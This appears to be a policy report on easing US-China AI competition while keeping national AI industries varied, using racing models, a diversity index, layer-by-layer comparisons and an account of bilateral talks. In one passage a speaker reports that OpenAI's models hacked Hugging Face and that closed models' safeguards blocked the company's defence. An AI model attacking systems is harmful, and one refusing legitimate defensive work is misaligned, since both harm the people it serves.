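# Easing Competition Between AI Powers While Keeping National AI Innovation Varied and Complementary

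## The rivalry, the countries and the two aims

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each worries about what the other might do with a larger lead. Most other countries depend on one or both of them for AI models and the computers those models run on. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed measures to ease the pressure between the two, reasoning that a frightened competitor takes less care. Many of them also want other countries to keep their own AI industries, so that the world does not rely on one or two closed systems. It is hard to design a measure that serves both aims, because the quickest way to calm two rivals is often to let them settle matters without other countries.

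### The AI stack and who holds which layer

AI depends on a chain of inputs called the stack: minerals, energy, chips, data centres, cloud services, data, models and applications. Even the two leading countries rely on foreign suppliers for parts of it.

China's strongest advantage is in minerals. Chips need small amounts of gallium and germanium, and robot motors need magnets that contain rare earths. China mines around 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refines more than 90% and makes almost 95% of the finished permanent magnets, according to *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Its dominance is therefore greater in processing than in mining. The IEA estimates that a refinery costs 20% to over 150% more to build outside the dominant supplier, so China's position will not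 weaken quickly.

Control over chips is much more scattered. American companies do most of the design. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. But TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. In the second quarter of 2026 it held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Chipmakers also depend on a few critical suppliers. Brause and Mulani's *Visions of Sovereign AI* names the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and two South Korean firms that dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI processor. Together, Europe, Japan and South Korea also supply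 optics, wafers, measuring equipment and specialised materials, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

China makes AI chips too, though in small numbers. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Without foreign memory, that share could be around 1% by 2028. How far China can catch up therefore depends a good deal on Korean memory.

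Data centres use chips and electricity to provide computing power, usually called compute. By 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, roughly what New York State draws at its peak, and Stanford HAI reports that American data centres use more energy than those of any other region. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies also run much of the cloud business, which rents out compute, so a firm outside the United States that wants to run AI at scale is likely to rent from an American company.

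A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and on Epoch AI's index every one from 2023 to early 2026 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Few "notable" models, which Epoch AI's staff select for technical advances, influence or historical importance, come from outside these two countries. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 50 American models, 30 Chinese, five South Korean and two from the whole of Europe. The totals rise as staff add older releases, and Brookings cites a later tally of 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models, which leaves the order unchanged.

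China is particularly strong in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) cites a recent example, Kimi K3 from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, as evidence of how fast the country is advancing. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, though in October the gap in cyber skills was six to seven months. For a country without a frontier laboratory, an almost free model that is a few months behind the best closed ones is a serious alternative to an American subscription.

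The countries are harder to rank on applications and data. American companies earn far more from AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms take in about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But China is ahead in factories. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, some 4.5 times Japan's stock, according to figures published by Brookings. Japan's advantage is decades of operating data from its own machines and production lines, which rivals cannot get online.

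### AI powers, middle powers and sovereign AI

Only the United States and China are AI powers, meaning states that can compete across most of the AI stack. A middle power is a country or union that has substantial AI assets but cannot cover the whole stack alone. Japan is a clear example. It has robotics, materials and precision engineering, but Noetra, its new initiative to build models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors and so remains exposed to American law.

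The European Union is harder to place. *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, a Brookings Institution study by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), assesses each layer separately, and its full report groups the EU with the two AI powers because member states lead in every layer except computing hardware. Brause and Mulani place it much lower, among those only beginning to reduce their dependence. The lower placing seems more accurate for judging who can compete with Washington and Beijing. The EU produced only two notable models in a year, and its assets belong to separate member states that compete over where to put data centres and whose national champion should lead, so it does not act as a single power. The Brookings scoring also has China leading in every layer, including chip design, despite Huawei's tiny output, so its "leading" category covers a very wide range of capability.

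Export controls and sovereign AI recur throughout the debate. An export control is a legal restriction on supplying goods, software, technology or access to foreign users. In 2025, for instance, the US government required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision. Sovereign AI is a policy of keeping enough domestic control over AI to act on national interests. For example, Singapore's SEA-LION models for Southeast Asia were built partly to avoid what their backers saw as a "West Coast American bias" in existing models.

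Sovereign AI need not mean self-sufficiency. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls full self-sufficiency "a logistical impossibility for most countries" and proposes judging sovereignty partly by agency, the capacity to make one's own choices while still depending on others. Tanner and colleagues propose a similar approach, "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer, diversifies its suppliers, and insists on portability, the ability to move data and applications between suppliers at a bearable cost.

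### Two aims that can pull apart

Competitive pressure is the incentive to move faster, or take less care, because a rival may get ahead. One of the two aims is to lower this pressure between the AI powers. It is debatable how binding the pressure is. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026) observes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that this statement undercuts the industry's claim that it cannot escape the race.

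The other aim, which concerns everyone else, is to have many AI innovation systems, different enough that each gains from working with the others. An AI innovation system consists of the firms, laboratories, universities, funders, rules and infrastructure through which a country or region develops and uses AI. Such variety is a form of insurance. Clément Delangue, who heads the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told the same Security Council meeting that when OpenAI's models hacked his company that summer, his team tried to defend itself with closed American models. Their safeguards blocked the work, he said, and the team fought off the attack with an open model from China.

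If Washington and Beijing agreed that nobody may release a frontier model without months of outside testing and inspectors in the data centre, each would have less reason to fear that the other would rush ahead recklessly. The big American and Chinese laboratories could absorb the cost, but a Korean consortium or a French start-up might not be able to. Its customers would then have to rely on an American or Chinese system, which it was meant to help them avoid. Roytburg notes that the testing, verification and coordinated pace that OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for are easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. Pakistan warned the same meeting that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

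Pursuing variety can also intensify the rivalry. If many governments responded to their dependence by funding national champions and closing their markets, there would be more AI systems but also more competitors, each with a reason to hurry. Tanner and colleagues warn of "AI islands" with incompatible standards if every country tried to control its own full stack. There would be many such islands, but they would be of little use to one another.

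### December 2026

In September, the United States and China discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments then agreed on a further round in November and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Both countries have still kept tightening controls. The United States keeps adding restrictions on advanced computing, according to Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), and the number of mineral categories under Chinese export controls has tripled since 2023, by the IEA's count. Two groupings have also formed. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories. The Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members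 by November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

### What the governments say they want

The United States wants to lead in AI and to have other countries build on its technology. Vice President J.D. Vance, quoted in Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack*, has called the country the leader in AI and said the administration "plans to keep it that way". The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents American technology as the standard for the world, and an export programme offers foreign buyers complete packages of hardware, data systems, models and security. The government argues that this programme extends American leadership and spares partners from depending on an adversary's technology. Buyers would get some of the best systems available, backed by American development finance, but because the systems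 come as a bundle, buyers may find it hard to replace them one layer at a time.

Scott argues in *Beyond the Space Race* that AI progress has no finish line comparable to a moon landing, so talk of "winning" mostly adds to the fear of falling behind. President Trump said in September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", even as his treasury secretary proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security.

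The Chinese government calls AI an international public good. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) uses the phrase to describe the new organisation's purpose, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes its aim as AI "for the benefit of all humanity". UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that every nation needs a seat at the table. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, writing in Tsinghua CISS, contrasts this outlook with one that treats AI as a strategic asset to be guarded with export controls and alliances.

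The contrast is too simple, because China's government also pursues self-reliance in chips and models, keeps major foreign internet platforms out of its market and has used its hold on minerals. Its 2025 controls on seven heavy rare earths forced some carmakers to cut or halt production. Open models widen access, but they also serve China's interests because, as Scott notes, they shape technical standards and reduce reliance on American technology. The commentator Zhang Yue sets out a more modest Chinese position in Yicai Global. Zhang accepts that the two countries will go on competing in chips, frontier models and military technology, and proposes that they list separately the areas where they can cooperate, such as safety and basic science.

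The middle powers have no common spokesman and often disagree, even within Europe, where France at first opposed the EU's joining Pax Silica. But they all want to keep a choice. Brookings describes the goal as having enough capacity, portability and bargaining power "to prevent dependence from becoming subordination", without trying to match the AI powers or break with either. Recent experience explains their concern. In June 2026 an American directive barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The company couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for all users, including those in allied countries, until the government lifted the controls.

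### Seven kinds of measure

The proposals for easing the rivalry, widening the field or doing both fall into seven kinds:

1. Government talks and an incident channel, through which Washington and Beijing discuss risks and warn each other of serious AI events.
2. Agreed limits on AI development, with verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply.
3. Export controls and access rules that hold back dangerous capabilities without cutting off countries that pose no threat.
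4. Scientific collaboration that continues across the divide, with safeguards for sensitive work.
5. Open-weight models as a shared base on which many countries can build.
6. Pooled money, computing power and purchasing among middle powers.
7. Common standards and overlapping membership that keep rival AI blocs open and compatible.

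## Measuring competitive pressure, diversity and complementarity

A policy can only help if it fits the problem. Inspecting data centres will do little for a country whose software all depends on one foreign supplier, and subsidising a national model won't help much when two governments fear each other. Before choosing a policy, it helps to know how much competitive pressure the rivals put on each other, how many distinct AI systems exist, and whether those systems complement one another. Researchers have formal models of competitive pressure and an index of diversity. Complementarity has no standard measure, but comparing countries one layer of the AI stack at a time gives a fairly good picture of it.

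### Why rivals take less care

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a contest between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has only a few parts:

- Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
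- The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.
- Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins. At e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

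Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. When µ = 1, the weakest possible team could draw level with the strongest this way. When µ = 5, doing so closes only a fifth of the gap, and skill mostly decides the contest.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. Both begin with full safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Since a rival's victory is worth nothing to it, this raises its expected payoff by 0.01. But the cut also makes its victory slightly more dangerous, and since it already had an even chance of winning, this lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore cuts, and the other reasons the same way. Both keep cutting until the gain equals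 the loss, at a safety level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. For n teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), or full safety if that comes to 1 or more.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then with the same values each sets its safety at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.45. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages two thirds and its safety one third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67%. If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. The leader can keep its safety as high as its lead divided by the enmity, because at that level the follower no longer finds it worthwhile to take extra risks to catch up. The gap averages one third, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

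The formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases, with µ = 1 throughout:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving enmity removes the danger entirely for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, and lowers it in every other case. Extra teams usually increase the danger, because a team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by making its own victory unsafe than a team with an even chance. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the danger, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five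 then lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. If everyone's capability is public, the same change raises it from about 10% to 22%.

These results are awkward for anyone who wants both less competition between countries and more varied national AI innovation. A government that funds a national champion adds a team, and two governments that compare their best AI systems add information. On a quick reading, the model implies that it is better to have a small number of secretive competitors.

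I don't think the conclusion holds up quite so simply, even within the model.

Companies publish test scores for each new model, so complete ignorance is no longer possible. The realistic comparison is between teams that know only their own strength and teams that know everyone's. At an enmity of 0.5, the better-informed pair is safer, with a risk of 42% against 56%. However, Armstrong and colleagues model only information about capability, not news of accidents or evidence that a rival runs its safety tests, and they concede that secrecy can hinder the trust that lowers enmity. A channel for reporting incidents is therefore easier to defend than an exchange of capability forecasts.

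A new team's effect on risk also depends on its position in the race. When capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between the first and second teams. Extra teams raise the risk because each one makes a close race for first place more likely. A laboratory that stays well behind the second team, or that builds something else entirely, does not change that gap. More countries developing AI therefore need not add pressure, provided that they do not all pursue the same frontier.

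The gap and the enmity can also change together. Suppose the gap between the leader and the follower is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, which gives the leader a safety level of 0.6. A policy that holds the follower back might widen the gap to 0.4. If it also doubled the enmity to 1, the leader's safety level would drop to 0.4 and a disaster would become more likely.

### Unequal rivals and contested inputs

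In this model every team draws its capability from the same range and competes equally with every other, which is hardly true of AI. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu et al., 2022) simulates a population of developers who choose between safe and unsafe work and tend to imitate those who do well. When a few developers have many connections and most have few, the conflicts that arise in a uniform population ease considerably. A regulator can then shift the whole population by concentrating on the well-connected minority. This result supports starting with a few large companies rather than with every laboratory. But the networks are simulated, and a policy that relies on the best-connected companies to set the example could also entrench them.

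Rivals can undermine each other's AI development as well as skimp on safety. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) map how a country turns processors, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers into AI capability. These inputs take different amounts of time to expand, so a country with plenty of processors may still be held back by a lack of electricity. Once it reaches its domestic limits, it can keep growing for a while on foreign supplies. At every point, a country that feels threatened can either build up its own inputs or degrade its rival's through economic pressure, cyberattack or force. Clancy and Naugle mention Iran's use of drones against data centres. In their diagram, the rival has the same options.

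The diagram has not yet been turned into a simulation and has no term for safety, so it cannot confirm or refute the 2013 results. It is useful for identifying other signs of competition to watch, such as new restrictions on chips or minerals. Two countries could keep up their safety testing while the contest between them worsened, and such restrictions would appear well before any change in their laboratories.

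### The dispute over the word "race"

The 2013 model gives the whole prize to whoever finishes first, and people disagree about whether AI has such a prize. The belief that it does has had practical effects. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri asks whether giving up safety rules would help a country's security if there were a race, without arguing about whether there is one, and rejects all three assumptions that the case for giving them up needs.

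One assumption is that a lead lasts. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Individual models' leads have also been short. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped its capabilities index for about a year from March 2023, but the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Still, national leads have been somewhat more durable than company leads. The United States has stayed ahead throughout, and its average lead of seven months is long enough for a government to think it worth defending.

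Another assumption is that safety rules slow innovation substantially. Abiri replies that companies find clear rules helpful and that uncertainty about liability can paralyse them. Much of the research behind this reply concerns environmental regulation, including a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. These findings may not apply to AI. A carmaker can fit a cleaner engine without missing its chance to sell the car, but if a model's lead lasts three months, three months of testing before release uses up the whole lead. When leads are shorter, a country gains less by defending them, but a delay hurts the leading company more.

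The last assumption is that moving faster without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. Abiri's case is much stronger here. Without oversight, rivals and criminals get better tools for cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, and for biological weapons later on. In the long run, a government may deploy systems it cannot control. A lead of a few months offers little protection against these harms, since they spread beyond the country that neglected safeguards.

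Scott objects to the word "race" because AI has no finish line. Even artificial general intelligence, the usual candidate, has no agreed definition. Being first may therefore bring only a passing advantage. Much of the benefit goes to whoever gets the technology into wide use, and Scott cites the history of the internet and GPS, which suggests that this can happen through broad collaboration. Recent events in South Korea partly support this argument. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports Chinese analysts' view that cost and ease of customisation now matter alongside performance. The article comes from a state-run newspaper with an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Korean developers did adopt Chinese models in large numbers while American models were still the most capable.

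One argument for calling AI competition a "race" is that AI increasingly helps to build better AI. If that process speeds up, a small lead might grow until no other country can close it, which would be something like a finish line. A steadily widening gap between the leading country and the next would be evidence for this view.

For the purpose of choosing a measure, it isn't necessary to settle the matter. Pressure comes from what rivals believe, and officials who expect to lose everything by coming second will behave as though they are in a race. The things to look for are:

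- how close the second country is to the first;
- how much time a developer would save by skipping its safety work;
- how each government describes the other's success;
- whether anyone is dropping rules, shortening tests or restricting a rival's supplies and giving the rivalry as the reason.

When the gap is small and enmity is modest, powers mainly need to reassure each other about safety. When enmity is high, they probably have to discuss shared dangers before exchanging any information about capabilities.

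### Counting distinct systems

Diversity is easier to measure, but also easier to exaggerate. Andy Stirling's *A general framework for analysing diversity in science, technology and society* (2007) separates it into three properties. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the total is spread among them, and disparity is how different they are from one another. Ten national AI industries would have high variety, but they would have low balance if one of them produced 95% of all models, and almost no disparity if all ten sold the same model under different names.

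Stirling combines the three in one index. For every pair of systems, multiply their shares of the total by each other and by the disparity between them, then add up the results:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

pᵢ and pⱼ are the two shares, dᵢⱼ is the disparity from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), and the sum counts each pair twice. The full version also has exponents that let the user give more weight to disparity or balance.

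The notable models of 2025 illustrate the index. Brookings cites a tally of 102 models, of which 59 were American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean, giving shares of 0.578, 0.343 and 0.078. If the three countries' models are completely different from one another, every d is 1 and the index is 0.54. This converts to an effective number of countries, which is easier to interpret. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.458, or about 2.2. The field is therefore as concentrated as if 2.2 countries of equal size shared it, compared with a value of 3 if the three countries had produced equal numbers of models.

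Small producers barely change the effective number of places. Stanford HAI, working from an earlier snapshot of the same database, also lists one model each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Adding these four raises the number of places from three to seven, but the effective number rises only to about 2.4. A policy that produces one notable model in each of several countries would therefore change the balance very little.

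Counts of notable AI models by country are less reliable than they look. South Korea's total rose from five to eight after its science ministry asked for a further check, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). Four of the eight come from a single company, LG AI Research. Models whose authors work in several countries can also be counted more than once. The list for 2026 is narrower so far, with only the United States, China and South Korea having any notable models from that year as of August, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026).

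Changing what is counted changes the answer more. Epoch AI also tracks large-scale models, a broader category in which the European Union has 45 and the United Kingdom 42. The United States has over half of these models and China a quarter, so the effective number could reach about 3 at most, even if the rest were scattered among dozens of countries. A chart by the writer Poleg instead adds up the estimated compute used to train notable models, and the United States and China account for nearly all of it. An effective number based on compute would therefore be about 2 or lower. Compute is the better measure of who can build at the frontier, while the broader count better shows where the skills to build models exist.

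### When two models are less than two

The calculations so far have set every disparity d to 1, which greatly overstates how much the countries' models differ. If South Korea's models were close relatives of China's, with a disparity of only 0.2, Stirling's index D would fall from 0.54 to 0.50. The effective number adjusted for disparity, 1/(1 − D), would fall from 2.2 to 2.0, almost as if the Korean models did not exist. If shared chips and methods halved the disparity between all three countries, it would be about 1.4. These disparities are made up for illustration, but shared technology does reduce diversity, because models built on the same base model can inherit the same flaws, and developers that depend on the same chips can lose their supply on the same day.

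*Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korean developers published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were built on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and only 14.9% on Korean ones. Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounted for 46.8%. Counting each of the 1,845 as a separate Korean system would overstate their diversity. Grouped by the nationality of their base models, they have an effective number of about 2.5.

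That is still an improvement on 2023. According to the figures in Ma, American models were the base for 79.5% of new Korean releases that year and Chinese models for 1.2%, so the effective number could not have been above 1.6. Korean commentators worry, with some reason, about dependence on China, but the arrival of Chinese models has made Korean developers less dependent on any single country than they were three years earlier.

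Governments that fund independent models have to decide what counts as independent. When South Korea dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI from its national model contest in January 2026, Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung set a demanding standard, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). He said a team that starts from an existing open model should completely reset the trained parameters and rebuild them with data it has secured itself. Both companies nevertheless have a model among the eight on the notable list, where this standard is not a criterion.

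Even a model that passes probably still runs on Nvidia processors made by TSMC. The right measure of disparity depends on the danger. If a government fears that Washington will cut off access, two American models with entirely different designs have a disparity of zero, because one order can block both. If it fears a hidden flaw in a popular base model, disparity depends on whether the models were built from the same base, whatever their nationality. A country can calculate a separate index for each danger, and the lowest one shows where it most needs more variety. Clancy and Naugle suggest a simple companion measure of dependence, the share of a country's total AI computing power that it controls itself.

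### Comparing strengths layer by layer

Countries with diverse AI systems may still have little to exchange. Five countries that each build a general-purpose chatbot and nothing else would have variety and balance, but none would need the others. Complementarity requires two partners to be strong at different layers of the stack, so the test is to compare them layer by layer. They have a basis for exchange if each is clearly ahead at one or more layers, but if only one is ahead anywhere, the other depends on it.

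A rough rating of four countries by their share of world supply looks like this:

| Layer | United States | China | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined minerals and magnets | Little | Strong | Little | Little |
| Processor design | Strong | Some | Little | Little |
| Fast memory for AI chips | Some | Little | Little | Strong |
| Wafers and chipmaking materials | Some | Some | Strong | Some |
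| Compute and cloud services | Strong | Some | Little | Little |
| Models | Strong | Strong | Little | Some |
| Industrial robots | Some | Strong | Strong | Some |

Japan and South Korea complement each other well. Japan is ahead in materials and robots, and South Korea in memory and models. But neither designs many processors or has much compute, so they would still need to get both from elsewhere. The United States and South Korea also complement each other, but more narrowly. American companies lead in processor design, compute and models, while South Korea's advantage is valuable but concentrated in memory.

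The choice of layers affects the result. If memory and materials shared a single row called "chip inputs", Japan and South Korea would look alike there, and the comparison would miss much of what they can offer each other. The rating scale also affects the result. If China counts as a leader in every layer, it appears to need nothing from other countries.

Per-person figures can mislead in the same way. South Korea files more AI patents per person than any other country, with 14.31 per 100,000 people against 6.95 in China and 4.68 in the United States, according to The Korea Times (2026). But China's total is still about thirteen times South Korea's because its population is so much larger. A partner looking to buy or borrow needs to know the total supply. In robotics, for example, the same report counts 295,000 new industrial robots in China, 44,500 in Japan, 34,200 in the United States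 and 30,600 in South Korea. For research, co-authorship records can show whether an apparent fit has led to joint work.

The United States and China also pass the test easily. The United States leads in processors, memory and compute, and China leads in minerals and robots. Yet each restricts what the other needs. Complementarity lets both sides gain from cooperation, but it also gives each something to withhold. Whether it eases their rivalry depends on how quickly the buyer could find another supplier and how much the seller would lose by cutting the buyer off. Brookings sees the mutual dependence between the United States and its partners in Europe, Japan and South Korea as a reason for all sides to show restraint, and warns the partners against using it to apply pressure. That advice is sound but incomplete, because restraint is more likely if no single government holds an input that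 everyone else lacks.

The test also helps in deciding what a new national project should build. Japan's Noetra, for example, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations, builds on an existing Japanese strength that foreign partners would find hard to copy. It should therefore add to complementarity as well as to the number of national models, whereas another general chatbot would have added only to the number. It also keeps Japan out of the most crowded part of the competition.

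### Deciding where to cooperate, compete or keep apart

The same two countries can be partners in one field and rivals in another. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi Haotian of Peking University (2025) proposes sorting fields by the level and identifiability of the risk that AI brings to each. The level of risk is how much harm could result, whatever its probability, and identifiability is how likely people are to spot the risk. Technical tests and audits can often find a faulty algorithm or a data leak early, but are much worse at finding slow social effects or the consequences of complex systems interacting.

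Qi leaves probability out of the level of risk because it would overlap with identifiability. The two properties then give four kinds of relationship:

| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to identify | Joint control of dangers, even between rivals. Example: AI and nuclear weapons | Active cooperation. Examples: smart factories, farming |
| Hard to identify | Racing and confrontation. Examples: autonomous weapons, cyber operations | Cautious separation. Examples: entertainment, the energy use of computing |

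When a danger is severe and easy to see, even governments that distrust each other have a reason to control it together. Qi's main example is the 2024 meeting in Lima, where the Chinese and American presidents stressed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. This limited cooperation is meant to prevent miscalculation, and neither side expects to develop anything jointly. Friendlier partners can go further. The EU and Japan, for instance, added rules on cross-border data flows to their trade agreement, and the rules took effect in 2024.

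Countries have the most room for shared projects where risks are low and easy to identify. Qi cites German and Chinese work on digital factories, as well as international programmes that use AI to monitor crops. Failures in these fields are usually visible and limited, so partners can share data and methods without much fear. The fields also suit countries with different strengths and are a natural place for middle powers to join in.

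Severe risks that are hard to identify produce the most dangerous relationship, because neither side can tell what the other's systems will do or whether the other side can control them. Each then strengthens its own defences and looks for allies. Qi places autonomous weapons and AI-assisted cyber operations in this category, along with much of the American reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable model in early 2025. Where the risks are hard to identify but mild, countries mostly act independently, as the EU does in supporting its own creative industries. Separation in such fields reduces safety only slightly and may preserve distinct languages and cultures, so national variety has the fewest drawbacks there.

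Governments may disagree about how serious a risk is. According to Qi, China and the EU treat data security as a high risk, while the United States relies more on companies to regulate themselves. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, and the two sides agreed on a replacement only after Washington strengthened its protections. The risks of autonomous weapons are hard to identify, and the United States puts more emphasis on keeping the systems controllable, while Russia puts more on the military advantage they bring. Qi expects disagreements like this one to increase friction. Before proposing joint rules, a negotiator should ask each side to rate the risk separately.

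The table calls for care because Qi chose the cases as typical examples of each relationship, so they illustrate the theory without testing it. Cases can also be hard to sort in advance. Qi describes complex military uses and decision-support systems as hard to identify in general, yet puts nuclear command among the fields where the risk is easy to see. It seems everyone can see how bad an accident would be there, even if nobody could easily find the fault that would cause it. The account of confrontation also covers American actions far more than Chinese ones.

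However, fields can move within the scheme, which is its most useful feature. Better testing or more data can make a hidden risk visible, and Qi expects governments to shift from racing to joint control when that happens. A new capability can push a field the other way by turning a mild risk into a severe one. If two powers are racing in a field because neither can judge the danger, shared research on how to test for it may be a more realistic first step than a limit neither could check.

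## Setting up government talks and an incident channel

Talks demand the least of governments among these measures. Two governments can begin with a few officials and a telephone line, without giving up any capability, and either can walk away. The United States and China have held talks on and off since May 2024. By September 2026 they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel.

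Officials who set up such talks have seven things to settle, roughly in this order:

1. the mandate, or what the officials may exchange or agree to;
2. the delegations;
3. the agenda;
4. which incidents each side must report;
5. the contact points, meaning who picks up the phone;
6. confidentiality, or what the receiving side may do with the news;
7. follow-up, so that the talks outlive their first meeting.

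### What the two governments wrote down, and what they only said

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while China sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift export controls. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the same mismatch and adds that the discussion veered into politics and trade, but it gives the meeting's subject as military uses of AI. Since these two informed accounts differ on the subject, the delegations may well have disagreed about it too.

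According to the newsletter aisafetychina, the Geneva meeting led to the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima that November (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). But MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government wanted the policy for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only when and where to announce it.

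Official talks on AI then lapsed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no details of its scope. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. They started after about eighteen weeks. Both governments also used the phrase "strategic stability" for their wider relationship. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares their accounts and concludes that they meant different things by it.

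On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Beijing did not say at the time whether it accepted. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the subject in one sentence at the end of an account of trade talks.

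Less than a week later, both governments put a dialogue and an incident channel in writing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. The next exchange is due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. The American text also uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, although the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Neither quoted passage defines an incident. The Chinese foreign ministry also announced a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, in a one-page statement that AP's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes as giving few details.

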